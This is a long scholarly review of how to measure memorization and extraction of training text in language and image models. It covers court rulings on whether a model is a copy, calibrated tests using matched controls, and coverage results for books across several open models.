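*CopyJudge* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) automated all three steps for images, using GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can process images. One instance describes the composition, themes, colours and textures of a generated image and a copyrighted one. Another removes elements that copyright probably does not protect, such as generic concepts and common patterns. Three more instances score the similarity of what remains from 0 to 1 and give reasons. Each then receives the others' answers and may revise its score, for up to five rounds. A final instance combines the results, and a score above a threshold counts as infringement.

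They tested the system on 4,000 pairs of images that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 5, counting ratings of 4 or more as infringement. The system classified 75.7% of the pairs correctly, compared with 79.9% for a specialized program trained on 36,000 pairs from the same collection. The scores of the weakest methods in the comparison imply that only about 27% of the pairs counted as infringing, so answering "no" every time would have been right about 73% of the time, not far below either result.

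The system did much better on a smaller, balanced set of 120 images based on famous cartoon characters and artworks. It was right about 92% of the time for the characters and 93% for the artworks, compared with 62% and 82% for the specialized program. Liu and colleagues chose the infringing and non-infringing examples by hand, which may have left out many borderline cases.

They also measured how much the legal test contributed. On 200 pairs from the large collection, GPT-4o alone was right 73.7% of the time. Adding abstraction and filtration raised this to 76.5%. Showing the model some human-rated pairs instead also gave 76.5%, and it improved the detection of infringing pairs more. The complete system reached 78.5%. With so few pairs, and variation of one or two points between runs, the benefit of the legal steps is plausible but small.

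Two features of the design would worry an evaluator. The filtering model receives descriptions of both images, so it can identify which elements match before deciding which to discard. The procedure proposed in *Harbor Software* avoids this by filtering without the defendant's code. The filter also relies on GPT-4o to judge which elements are generic, without searching for earlier works that contain them. Liu and colleagues say the main limitation is the shortage of labelled examples. Their labels record how similar people found the images, and no court has ruled on any of the pairs.

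An evaluator could reduce both problems by giving the filtering model only the original and a collection of earlier works. But even a perfect version of CopyJudge would only compare two images. It would not show whether the generator had memorized the original, because Liu and colleagues assume the generator had access to it.

### What a memorization result proves in law

Lawyers on both sides of AI copyright cases cite extraction studies. Carlini, who led several of the first ones, finds this worrying in *privacy copyright and generative models* (2025) because he wrote them to study privacy and security. A hospital that releases a model trained on patient records has a problem if an attacker can recover even one record, whether or not copyright protects it.

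Haviv and colleagues argue that memorization is neither sufficient nor necessary for copyright infringement. Models often memorize things that copyright does not protect, such as phone numbers and standard product images. A model can also infringe without memorization, for example by drawing Super Mario, a character with thick copyright protection, in a scene that no training image shows. Haviv and colleagues therefore want researchers to judge outputs and ask whether similar ones would arise without access to the original.

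The phone number argument seems right, and the legal filter exists to address it. The Mario argument, like the earlier Darth Vader example, works only if memorization means storing a near-exact copy. It is still a strong objection to tests that detect only such copies.

They also deny that extraction proves that a model contains a copy. Researchers extracted passages of *The Great Gatsby* by prompting with other passages from it, whereas a PDF reader reliably recovers a document without any prior information about its contents. They suggest that nobody would call an encrypted file a copy if no one had the key. They compare extraction to reconstructing a picture from a brain scan, where a separate program supplies much of the detail.

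Cooper and Grimmelmann take the opposite view, that a model that has memorized a work is a copy of it under copyright law. US law defines a copy as an object that holds a work stably enough for people to perceive or reproduce it, if necessary with a machine. They argue that it does not matter that nobody can identify which weights hold the text.

Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, answer the brain-scan comparison directly. No separate program fills in the missing detail during extraction, because the model under study generates the text itself. The prompt affects whether anyone sees the memorized text, but a well-designed test can rule out the prompt as its source. This is a convincing reply on the question of memorization. It does not settle what the law should call a copy, and here Lemley and Cooper are more cautious than Cooper and Grimmelmann.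 They expect US courts to find a copy only when the work comes out with relatively little effort, and they distinguish three situations:

- From a short piece of the opening, Llama 3.1 70B generated a nearly exact copy of the whole of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. A court would probably find a copy in the model.
- The same procedure produced no close copy of Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, although Meta had trained on it. A court would probably find no copy.
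- Other works come out only after hundreds or thousands of attempts. Lemley and Cooper think there is probably no copy here either, because the model holds only the ingredients.

The *Sandman Slim* output mentioned James Stark and the name Sandman Slim, neither of which was in the prompt. The model had therefore learned something about the book that a test of wording would miss.

Works that take many attempts to reproduce are the hardest to classify. If one attempt in 1,000 reproduces a passage, it seems odd to call that output stored in the model and the other 999 newly made. Lemley and Cooper acknowledge the counterargument that the memorized passage might have a probability of one in 1,000 while each alternative has a probability of one in 100 million. A search for the most probable continuation could then return the passage every time, so the number of attempts needed depends on the decoding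 method. They also report that passages from comparable books published after training have probabilities between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻¹⁶. A probability of one in 1,000 is at least ten trillion times higher, which is overwhelming evidence of memorization, even if a court would not call the result a copy.

Under their approach, whether a model contains a copy would vary with the work, the model and the state of extraction research. Cooper and Lemley, who has represented AI companies in some of these cases, would prefer a law concerned only with what models output. They doubt that current US law allows this, whereas Haviv and colleagues think it already separates the two questions. An evaluator should therefore report the prompt, the decoding method and the number of attempts along with any extracted text, since a court may treat one attempt and 1,000 attempts differently.

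### Rulings in Munich and London

European courts have disagreed about whether a model can be a copy. In *GEMA v. OpenAI* (November 2025), brought by a German music-rights society, the Munich Regional Court found that ChatGPT's model contained copies of song lyrics, which also appeared in its outputs. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI* (2025), the High Court in London found that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs, because its weights do not directly store the pixels of training images.

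Lemley and Cooper point out that the cases involved different models, media and evidence, so both findings of fact could be correct. The legal reasoning is harder to reconcile. In July 2026 the Munich court ruled against Suno, whose model generates music, in another case brought by GEMA. *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (The Freelance, 2026) reports that the court held that memorization in the model was itself a reproduction, separate from the copying in training and in the outputs. The court compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files, which also discard some detail. On that reasoning, a work can be in a file even if no part of the file directly stores its pixels or notes.

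The Suno ruling also covers more than exact copies. The Munich Eye's *Munich Court Rules Against Suno in AI Music Copyright Dispute with GEMA* reports that the ruling prohibits outputs that closely imitate six well-known German songs. Rath (2026) reports in *Klage der Gema* that Suno must also pay damages.

Some of this may change. OpenAI's case was under appeal when Lemley and Cooper wrote. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* says Getty was due to ask the Court of Appeal in November 2026 to hold Stability AI liable. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* describes an opinion by an adviser to the EU's top court, under which Google might be liable for infringing output from its Gemini model. That opinion concerns outputs, which Haviv and colleagues say the law should focus on.

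US courts had not decided whether a model is a copy by the time Lemley and Cooper published. In September 2026 the parties in the combined lawsuits against OpenAI and Microsoft, including the *New York Times*, asked Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan to decide a different question without a trial: whether training on copyrighted works is fair use. Fair use is an exception that permits some unlicensed copying. Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, reports that Stein accepted 56 briefs from outside groups in November. A decision about the copies that developers make for training could still leave open whether the finished model also contains a copy.

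## Separating memorization from what the model would have predicted anyway

A chatbot will usually repeat a sentence on request, whether or not the sentence was in its training data. Cooper and Grimmelmann made this point with two short texts, and Cooper and colleagues made it on a larger scale in their 2026 paper on extractable memorization. They asked OLMo 2 32B Instruct, a chat model with public training data, to repeat the openings of 3,000 Wikipedia articles it had trained on and 3,000 newer ones. It repeated 70.1% of the openings from its training data exactly, and 70.6% of the others. Because the two rates are nearly equal, the 70.1% does not measure memorization, though an evaluator who tested only the training articles could have mistaken it for a memorization rate.

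The same mistake is possible with less obvious prompts. In 2024 Avi Schwarzschild and colleagues proposed that a model has memorized a text if a prompt shorter than the text can make the model produce it. A computer searches for the prompt, which often looks like gibberish. Cooper and colleagues tried this on Llama 2 13B, an older Meta model. A 14-token prompt produced the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's 17-token line about missing all the shots you don't take. But a 22-token prompt also produced a 23-token remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training ended. That prompt contained several of Brunson's words, which the method allows.

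The Brunson case is a single counterexample, and it relies on a looser rule for success. In 11 of 16 runs, the released code had accepted prompts that did not produce the target when Cooper and colleagues tried them. The researchers instead required an average probability of 0.9 per token. At that threshold, the whole 23-token remark might appear in only 9% of attempts (0.9²³). Still, the case shows why a short prompt is not enough to establish memorization. Schwarzschild and colleagues had found no false positives among random strings and recent news sentences, but they ran those checks on different models from those used for their main results.

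### Ranking a text among texts the model has not seen

Cooper and colleagues' solution is to put *candidates*, the texts under test, and controls through an identical procedure. The evaluator selects both by the same rule and fixes the whole procedure in advance, including the score, which is usually the generation probability. Each candidate then gets a p-value:

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the candidate) / (N + 1),

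where N is the number of controls. Suppose there are 19 controls and the candidate scores 0.004. The best control scores 0.02, the second best 0.001, and the rest less. One control scores at least as high as the candidate, so p = (1 + 1)/(19 + 1) = 0.10.

This candidate counts as memorized if the evaluator accepts a false-positive rate of 10%, but not at 5%. The same rule gives a calibrated threshold. The evaluator multiplies the accepted rate by N + 1, rounds down to a whole number K, and takes the Kth-highest control score as the threshold the candidate has to exceed. At 10%, K is 2 and the threshold is 0.001, which the candidate exceeds, but at 5%, K is 1 and the threshold is 0.02, which it does not.

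This controls false positives because a candidate the model never saw is one more text from the same source as the 19 controls. Its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, so it comes first or second 10% of the time. Statisticians call such scores *exchangeable*, meaning that swapping the candidate with a control would not change the probabilities. The 10% rate holds however the scores are distributed.

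Comparing candidates with controls removes the need for a list of forbidden prompts. Anything that makes all texts easier to produce raises the controls' scores, which raises the threshold for claiming memorization. When each prompt contains the text to repeat, the controls score as high as the candidates, so repetition is not evidence of memorization. An evaluator who tries 1,000 prompts on each candidate and keeps the best one has to search the same way for each control.

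There are several things a result does not show:

- The test limits false positives and provides no estimate of how much memorization it misses.
- The guarantee is an average over possible sets of controls. With 5,000 controls and an accepted rate of 0.1%, the true rate for the particular threshold would be somewhat higher than that in 44% of cases, though below 0.18% in 95% of them.
- The guarantee applies to one candidate at a time. Among 5,000 unseen candidates, a rate of 0.1% would produce about five false claims. To keep the chance of even one false claim to 5%, an evaluator with 5,000 controls could test only 250 candidates.

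The guarantee also covers the mixture of texts as a whole, not each type of text. A Wikipedia passage that counts upwards in Roman numerals is highly predictable, so if nearly all the controls are ordinary prose, it could easily pass the test for memorization even if the model hasn't memorized it. The overall false-positive rate would still be correct, but the claim that the model memorized that passage would be wrong. Claims about lists should therefore use other lists as controls.

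### Resolution

Whether the model has "seen" a text depends on how similar two texts must be to count as the same. Cooper and colleagues let the evaluator choose a passage length, a measure of distance and a tolerance, and they call this choice the *resolution*. A passage counts as seen if the training data contain any passage within the tolerance, so choosing a resolution amounts to choosing a level of generality.

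For example, the exact and near-exact sentences about the crow differ by three edits: "bit" for "little", "came" for "reached", and an added "to". They count as different texts at a tolerance of zero, but at a tolerance of three words, a model trained on either one counts as having seen both, so neither can serve as a control. A candidate that passes at this tolerance supports the claim that the model memorized text within three words of it, but not necessarily the same words.

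The experiments use tolerances of zero and five tokens in 50, which correspond to exact and near-exact wording. The mathematics would also work with a distance between meanings or plots. But Cooper and colleagues note that it is hard to design such a distance so that it detects memorization without also detecting generalization, and controls for plot and style raise other problems.

### Short and long passages from Wikipedia

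They applied the test to OLMo 2 32B, the version without chat training. The candidates were 5,000 passages from Wikipedia articles dated 2021 to 2023, all in the training data, and the controls were 5,000 passages from 2024 articles. Each prompt contained 50 tokens, and the model had to produce the next 10 or 50 tokens exactly.

| | Next 10 tokens | Next 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Training passages reproduced with greedy decoding | 7.54% | 0.74% |
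| False-positive floor | 1.84% | 0.04% |
| Probability needed to count as memorized, at a false-positive rate of 0.1% | 0.95 | 0.0000089 |
| Training passages above that probability, minus the false-positive rate | 1.06% | 2.64% |

The floor of 1.84% means that the model completed 91 of the 5,000 controls, since (1 + 91)/5,001 is 1.84%. Predictability could therefore explain about 24% of the short matches, though the comparison does not identify which ones. At 50 tokens the model completed only one control, and that passage contained text from before the cutoff.

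The lower half of the table uses probabilities, which reveal more than the yes-or-no result of greedy decoding. A 10-token continuation must be nearly certain to count as memorized, because the model also gives high probability to many continuations it never saw in training. A 50-token continuation needs a probability of only about nine in a million. Testing longer passages therefore reveals more than twice as much memorization, although the model reproduces them a tenth as often. Cooper and colleagues criticize several studies for counting short matches, in one case of only five words, without controls.

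Twelve of the 5,000 controls contained older text that the model may have trained on. The strictest setting uses the highest control score as its threshold, so a few bad controls can hide most of the memorization the test would otherwise find. Removing the twelve raised the memorized share at that setting from 0.44% to 3.06%.

Contamination of this kind makes the test underestimate memorization, but poor matching can make it overestimate memorization. I think the dates are a concern here because a model has learned a lot about the events of 2022 from newspapers and other websites, and nothing about those of 2024. An article about 2022 may therefore be easier to predict even if the model never trained on it. This probably matters less for 50 exact tokens than for 10, but some of the measured difference could still come from general knowledge of the period.

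### A census of four books

Evaluators often want to know how much of one particular book a model has memorized. With no population to sample from, Cooper and colleagues score the whole book. They slide a window along it, using 50 tokens as the prompt and the next 50 as the continuation, and do the same with a later book by the same author. The threshold is the highest window score in the later book, excluding quotations, rounded up to the next power of ten. The memorized share is the percentage of the older book's characters that fall in continuations scoring above the threshold. This procedure has no certified false-positive rate because neighbouring windows share most of their text and so are not independent draws.

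The results for Llama 3.1 70B vary greatly from book to book:

| Book in the training data | Later book used as the control | Threshold | Memorized | Memorized if the threshold were 100,000 times higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 10⁻²¹ | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 10⁻²⁷ | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | 10⁻²⁴ | 31.3% | 28.4% |
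| *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | 10⁻²⁴ | Almost none | – |

The last column matters because the threshold depends on a single window of one control book. For the first three books, the exact threshold makes little difference, since most of the memorized text stays above even a much higher one. *Killer Instinct* is a useful negative result because only one of its windows passed, even though Meta trained on this novel too.

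A later book can quote older text that the model has memorized. *Sunrise on the Reaping* repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven" and *The Hunger Games*. One famous line could raise the threshold close to 1 and hide nearly all the memorization in the older book. Cooper and colleagues therefore examined the highest-scoring passages in each control book one at a time. They used Claude, Anthropic's model, to search the web for earlier sources, and had a person verify each reused passage before removing it. They then set the threshold using the author's own new prose.

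The checking matters because each removal can only lower the threshold, which can only increase the memorized share. They removed nothing from the older books, so any quotations there still count. A well-known line quoted in *The Da Vinci Code* would add to that book's total even if the model had learned the line elsewhere.

The model would output 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word within 100,000 attempts, and allowing up to five token edits raises this to 18.7%. Even so, most of the memorized text would never appear in practice. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose calling a text "extractably memorized" only if it passes the threshold and the model would output it within a realistic number of attempts.

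How much text can realistically be extracted depends on the decoding method. *Beam search* extends many promising continuations in parallel. With about as much computation as 20 ordinary attempts per passage, it recovered 10.4% of the novel verbatim, including 1.8% that random sampling would probably not have produced in 100,000 attempts.

### Training with and without the text

Matched controls keep the model fixed and change the text. Another filter keeps the text fixed and changes the model. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, wanted to exclude familiar phrases, public knowledge and templates, which most measures of memorization pick up because they occur so often. They defined a text's *counterfactual memorization* as

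average score on the text of models trained with it − average score of models trained without it.

Suppose the score is the probability a model assigns to the correct continuation. If the average is 0.60 for models trained on an unusual sentence and 0.02 for models that weren't, the difference is 0.58. For a standard copyright notice, both averages might be 0.95, so the difference would be zero.

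This measure comes closest to capturing what the model would have predicted anyway, and it needs no matched texts, but it takes a lot of compute. In *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026) trained 50 extra models for each repetition of the experiment to compute it for just 50 passages. Each model had 124 million weights, and Llama 3.1 70B has over 500 times as many. An outsider cannot compute the measure for a commercial model without its training data and training method.

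Counterfactual memorization can also miss repeated text. If a poem appears on 500 web pages, leaving one page out of the training data changes almost nothing, so the poem's score is near zero even if every model can recite it. An evaluator can remove all the copies, but must then decide which variants count as copies, which is again a choice of resolution. The measure also averages over many training runs, so it describes what a training method tends to memorize. Morris and colleagues wanted a definition that depends only on the finished model and the text, and they treat counterfactual memorization as a version of their own measure with a different reference model.

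### Trying unrelated prompts

Tiwari and colleagues designed *prior-aware memorization*, a filter that needs less compute because it requires no training. In their example, a model continues a prompt ending "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe", which may be probable only because the name is a common placeholder. They therefore divide a continuation's probability after its own prompt by its average probability after thousands of random prompts from the training data. The continuation counts as memorized if this ratio is high and its probability after its own prompt is above a minimum.

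They estimated each average from 5,000 random prompts and repeated this five times. In the largest Llama and OPT models they tested (OPT is an older family of Meta models), between 55% and 90% of the texts that met the minimum probability failed the ratio test. The highest figure was for four-token names of people, places and organizations. Even in a set of 50-token continuations that each occurred only once in the training data, about 40% failed.

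These figures seem too high to me as estimates of false memorization. Cooper and colleagues' controls suggest that predictability explains at most about 5% of exact matches among 50-token passages from Wikipedia. The two studies use different models and data, but they also set the threshold differently. Tiwari and colleagues use the average ratio for a few stock sentences, such as "Thank you for your time and consideration". The second half of that sentence is very likely after the first half but unlikely after a random prompt, so its ratio may be high for reasons unrelated to memorization. A threshold based on such sentences could reject texts that the model has memorized. Tiwari and colleagues acknowledge that their threshold does not guarantee any particular false-positive rate.

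Some of their examples are also hard to interpret. One long passage, a scene in which a ship's purser asks a woman called Emma whether she can read and write, has a ratio of only 1.48. Taken literally, this would mean that the rest of the scene is almost as likely after a random prompt as after its own beginning. Perhaps the published scores are on a different scale.

The method can go wrong in two other ways. In the earlier example of 2 to the power of 100, the 31 digits are very likely after the question and very unlikely after anything else, so the ratio is enormous even if the model does the multiplication. Matched controls would handle this case, because a model that can multiply would do just as well on problems it had never seen. A model might also have memorized a text so strongly that it produces the text after many unrelated prompts. The ratio would then be low, and the filter would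 classify the text as common.

Tiwari and colleagues support their method with a correlation of 0.71 between the two measures across the 50 passages, so one measure accounts for about half (0.71²) of the variation in the other. They recommend the ratio for ranking texts, not as a calibrated replacement for retraining.

| Filter | Cost | Main assumption | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched controls | Thousands of unseen texts, but no training | The controls are as predictable as the candidate would be if unseen | Controls that are too hard to predict produce false claims |
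| Counterfactual memorization | Many training runs | The evaluator can remove the text and its variants | Text with many remaining copies scores near zero |
| Prior-aware memorization | Thousands of extra prompts per text | Memorized text is likely only after its own prompt | Arithmetic looks memorized, and very famous text looks common |

For an existing large model, matched controls seem the best of the three when suitable controls exist. Sometimes there are none. For example, there can be no new Sherlock Holmes stories by Arthur Conan Doyle, so an evaluator would have to use recent mysteries by other writers and say that the match is loose.

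### Completing text that was not in the training data

Some researchers doubt that producing a text is good evidence of memorizing it. To test this, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained a model with 1.6 billion weights on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. It could complete 151,598 passages from its training data exactly, producing 25 tokens from the preceding 25. They then deleted every exact copy of these passages from the data and trained a new model from scratch, which still completed about 40% of them.

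They then repeated the experiment with stricter deletion, removing any stretch of text that shared five or more consecutive tokens with one of the passages. The share fell to about 1%, and what remained was mostly patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. They also searched the training data for text similar to a random sample of the passages the model could still complete after the deletion, and found near-duplicates of every one. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeats the experiment with another model, OLMo-2-1B, and notes that many of the passages it could complete were software licences and other boilerplate. Such texts circulate in many slightly different versions, so a model can still learn them after exact copies are deleted.

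Cooper and colleagues reply that near-duplicates are training data for practical purposes. A model that completes a famous passage after training on a slightly different copy has memorized it, so the passage is not a counterexample. This seems right for most of the 40%. The two groups disagree less than their exchange suggests, because Liu and colleagues also conclude that the problem is defining training data by exact overlap. The Roman numerals are a real case of completion without memorization, and a comparison with other counting sequences would show this.

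Another of Liu and colleagues' results is harder to explain by near-duplicates. They took a social media post by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that was almost certainly too recent for their models to have seen, copied it up to 2,000 times, and replaced about half the tokens in each copy with random ones. After brief further training on the damaged copies, even a model with 0.5 billion weights could complete the original post exactly.

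At a tolerance of five tokens in 50, none of the damaged copies is close enough to count as the post. Under Cooper and colleagues' definition, the post is therefore unseen, and flagging it would formally be a false positive. But the model obviously learned the post from those copies, so a test would still be right to flag it, and the evaluator would need a wider tolerance to describe what happened. A developer could use damaged copies in the same way to hide test answers or copyrighted text from a search of the training data.

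### How much a model can hold

Morris and colleagues have a different reason to doubt that extraction shows memorization, which is that a suitable prompt can make a language model output almost any text. They also trained small models on carefully deduplicated web text and asked them to complete both training passages and unseen ones. With very little training data, the models completed every training passage from its first 32 tokens. As the data grew, the share of training passages they completed fell until it nearly matched the share for unseen passages. Morris and colleagues conclude that all extraction from a large enough deduplicated dataset is due to generalization.

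Cooper and colleagues object that Morris and colleagues did not remove near-duplicates from the unseen passages. They also argue that a negative result for one procedure does not undermine a calibrated positive result from another. I would add that Morris and colleagues' experiment is a matched comparison. It found no difference for its models and data, whereas the Wikipedia comparison found a clear one for OLMo. Exact completion is also a crude measure, since Morris and colleagues could, in some of their experiments, identify training passages very accurately but extract none of them.

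Their estimate of capacity helps explain the difference. They measured it by training models on random sequences, which contain no patterns to generalize from. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × log₂ 2,048 = 704 bits. They calculated how many of those bits the trained model had memorized, and added more sequences until the total stopped rising. For a model with 6.86 million weights, the total levelled off at about 25 million bits, enough for about 36,000 sequences. Storing each weight with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

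These figures are what training achieved, not a theoretical maximum, and they vary by model. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the same approach to its own family of small models and obtained only about 0.78 bits per weight.

At the higher estimate of 3.6 bits per weight, Llama 3.1 70B could hold about 250 billion bits. Meta trained it on roughly 15 trillion tokens, so that is less than one bit for every 50 tokens. This is a long extrapolation from small models, but it is plausible that a large model memorizes almost nothing about a typical web page. But capacity need not be spread evenly across texts. More than half of *The Da Vinci Code* lies in 50-token continuations that are at least 100,000 times as probable as any in the control book's own prose, an advantage of over 16 bits each.

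## Testing for exact and near-exact copying of text

Most studies of memorization test for exact wording, because a computer can check it without judging meaning. The evaluator takes a passage from the training data, gives the model the first part (the *prefix*) and checks whether it produces the rest (the *suffix*). The evaluator must choose the passages, where to split them, the decoding method, what counts as a match, how long a match must be, and how to combine the results. Any of these choices can greatly change the measured amount of memorization.

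In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that people could get a language model to output pieces of its training data verbatim. Their 2023 follow-up measured how much models reproduce, and found that the amount increases with the size of the model, the number of copies of a text in the training data, and the length of the prefix. The same year, Milad Nasr and colleagues extracted text from ChatGPT. Prefixes work poorly on chatbots, which tend to reply to a text instead of continuing it, so the team used the repeated-word prompt described earlier. Because OpenAI had not published its training data, they counted an output only if at least 50 tokens of it exactly matched a collection of text that OpenAI had probably used (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026, *Extracting books from production language models*).

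### Choosing and splitting the passages

A random sample of passages gives an average for the whole training set, which can hide a book the model has memorized completely. Cooper and colleagues (2025) sampled passages from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that Meta used for training. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 0.6% of the sampled passages but almost all of George Orwell's *1984*.

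To test one book, they move the sliding window described earlier ten characters at a time, with a 50-token prefix and a 50-token suffix. *The Great Gatsby* yields about 27,000 overlapping passages. The overlap helps because a model may complete a sentence from one starting point but not from another a few words away.

Testing a model on a whole book also detects memorization of text the book quotes. Phi 4's developers did not train it on whole copyrighted books, but it could still complete four short passages of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. These included a passage from the King James Bible and a line from a 2004 speech by Barack Obama. When unrelated models all complete the same few isolated passages, an evaluator should suspect that the passages are quotations.

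The result also depends on the length of the prefix. Llama 3.1 70B could complete about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* with 50-token prefixes and nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes. For a novel published after the model's training, the figure stayed at 0% at every prefix length, apart from the copyright notice, so the extra context does not make just any text predictable. Short prefixes therefore underestimate memorization, but results from long prefixes are less informative about what ordinary users will see, because few of them will paste in several pages of the book.

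### One attempt or many

Carlini's 2023 test used greedy decoding, which produces a single output, so the result is either yes or no. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024), by Jamie Hayes and colleagues, points out that this can miss text that users would often see. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), by Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*. Llama 1 13B's greedy continuation of one passage differs slightly from the novel, so the test misses it. But the exact text has a probability of 14.31%, so a user who samples would get it about once in seven attempts.

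Hayes and colleagues therefore call a text *(n, p)-discoverably extractable* if n attempts have a probability of at least p of producing it at least once. Suppose a single attempt succeeds with probability q. All n independent attempts fail with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, so

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

| Probability per attempt | 1 attempt | 20 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
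| 14.31% | 14.3% | 95.4% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 1% | 1% | 18.2% | 63.4% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 2.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |

*Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) solves the same formula for the number of attempts: n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q). For a 95% chance of seeing the *Gatsby* passage, n must be at least 19.4, which rounds up to 20 attempts.

The evaluator can calculate q without making these attempts by running the whole passage through the model once and multiplying the probabilities of every token in the suffix. This takes about as much computation as the greedy test, but it requires access to the model's probabilities, which companies usually do not provide for their commercial chatbots.

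Counting a passage as extracted also requires a minimum value of q, which Cooper and colleagues set at 0.1%. This is much stricter than a calibrated threshold. In one novel from 2025, no passage except the copyright notice and popular quotations reached even 10⁻¹⁵. Their figures are therefore lower bounds on memorization.

### Allowing small differences

An exact-match test can miss a memorized passage because of a single space. For one passage from *Gatsby*, Llama 2 70B had a 77.7% chance of producing text that differed from the novel by at most five token edits. The typical difference was whether a space followed the dash in "money—that". The model's chance of producing the exact text was below 0.1%, so the passage did not count as extracted under the exact test.

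The probability of an exact match can even be zero. Many systems sample only from the 40 most probable tokens at each step, so they cannot reproduce a text exactly if any of its tokens falls outside the top 40 at its step.

Adding up the probabilities of all the near matches is hard because there are so many. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than a trillion texts differ from a given 50-token suffix in at most two places. Estimating the total by sampling also takes a lot of computation. If the total probability is 0.1%, a reliable estimate needs about 100,000 samples per passage.

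Cooper and colleagues use beam search instead, which works because memorized text mostly follows the model's top choices. To have a probability of at least 0.1%, a 50-token continuation must average about 87% per token, and it can depart from the model's first choice at most nine times. The search keeps the 20 most probable partial continuations at each step and ends with up to 800 complete ones. Adding the probabilities of those within five edits of the suffix gives a lower bound on the total, because the search can miss some. For the *Gatsby* passage with an exact probability of 14.31%, the total is at least 71.6%.

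They compared the methods on 10,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B:

| Method | Exact match | Within five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Beam search, total probability of at least 0.1% | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The extraction rate for the same passages is therefore 0.61% or 2.57%, depending on the decoding method and the definition of a match. The rates for newer Wikipedia passages stayed near zero in every case, so allowing five edits added few false positives.

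Exact tests also miss more in larger models. Allowing five edits added 76 matching passages of *Gatsby* for Llama 2 7B and 1,606 for the 70B version. Comparing the two models by exact matches alone would therefore understate how much more the larger one had memorized.

### How long a match has to be

Tests for copying usually count only matches of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words. A short match may be a common phrase, but a long one is unlikely to be a coincidence, because each added word multiplies the number of ways the sentence could have continued.

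The 50-token threshold is arbitrary, and other researchers use different ones. *LLMs and Memorization* (2024) requires more than 160 matching characters, a figure based on its legal analysis. It also cites Nasr's finding that no chance matches in newspaper articles were longer than about 100 characters. Ahmed and colleagues require 100 words because they compare very long outputs with whole books, which makes accidental matches more likely.

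The minimum match length should be long enough that controls don't match, but short enough to catch passages that the model has memorized in pieces. Even a long match can be misleading when the text is a standard copyright notice, which a model could have learned from thousands of other books.

### Two hundred books and fourteen open models

Cooper and colleagues measure extraction across a whole book by its *coverage*, the share of its characters that lie in at least one extracted suffix. They measured coverage for 200 books from Books3 using 14 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They drew half of the books at random. The rest included popular books, obscure ones, and books by authors who were suing Meta.

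Most models had memorized very little of most books. Coverage was usually below 2%, even for Llama 3.1 70B, which had memorized more than the others. None of the models had memorized much of David Henry Hwang's play *M. Butterfly* or Graham Greene's *The Third Man*. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorized a few popular books almost completely. The table shows how coverage changes with the required probability for three models whose developers all used Books3.

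| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
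| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

A model's size does not determine how much of a book it memorizes. Llama 3.1 70B covered 49.1% of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, while DeepSeek V1 67B covered 3.9% and Qwen 2.5 72B covered 5.8%. In the table, the small Pythia model has higher coverage of *Sandman Slim* than the largest Llama at the 50% level, although both figures are tiny. Each new generation of Llama generally memorized more than the last, so training choices also matter.

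High coverage does not mean that someone could obtain the book this way, because the tester has to supply at least half of the text as prefixes to get the other half, and a suffix with a probability of 0.1% might take 1,000 attempts. To produce the near-exact copy of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* mentioned earlier, Cooper and colleagues therefore supplied only the book's first few characters, "Mr. and Mrs. D". Llama 3.1 70B then wrote 50 tokens at a time, continuing from its own earlier output. The model tended to stop at the end of a chapter, so the program inserted the next chapter heading. The result scored 0.992 for similarity to the original, where 1 is a perfect match. Cooper and colleagues call this an extreme case that does not represent most of the books they tested.

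### Thirteen books and four commercial models

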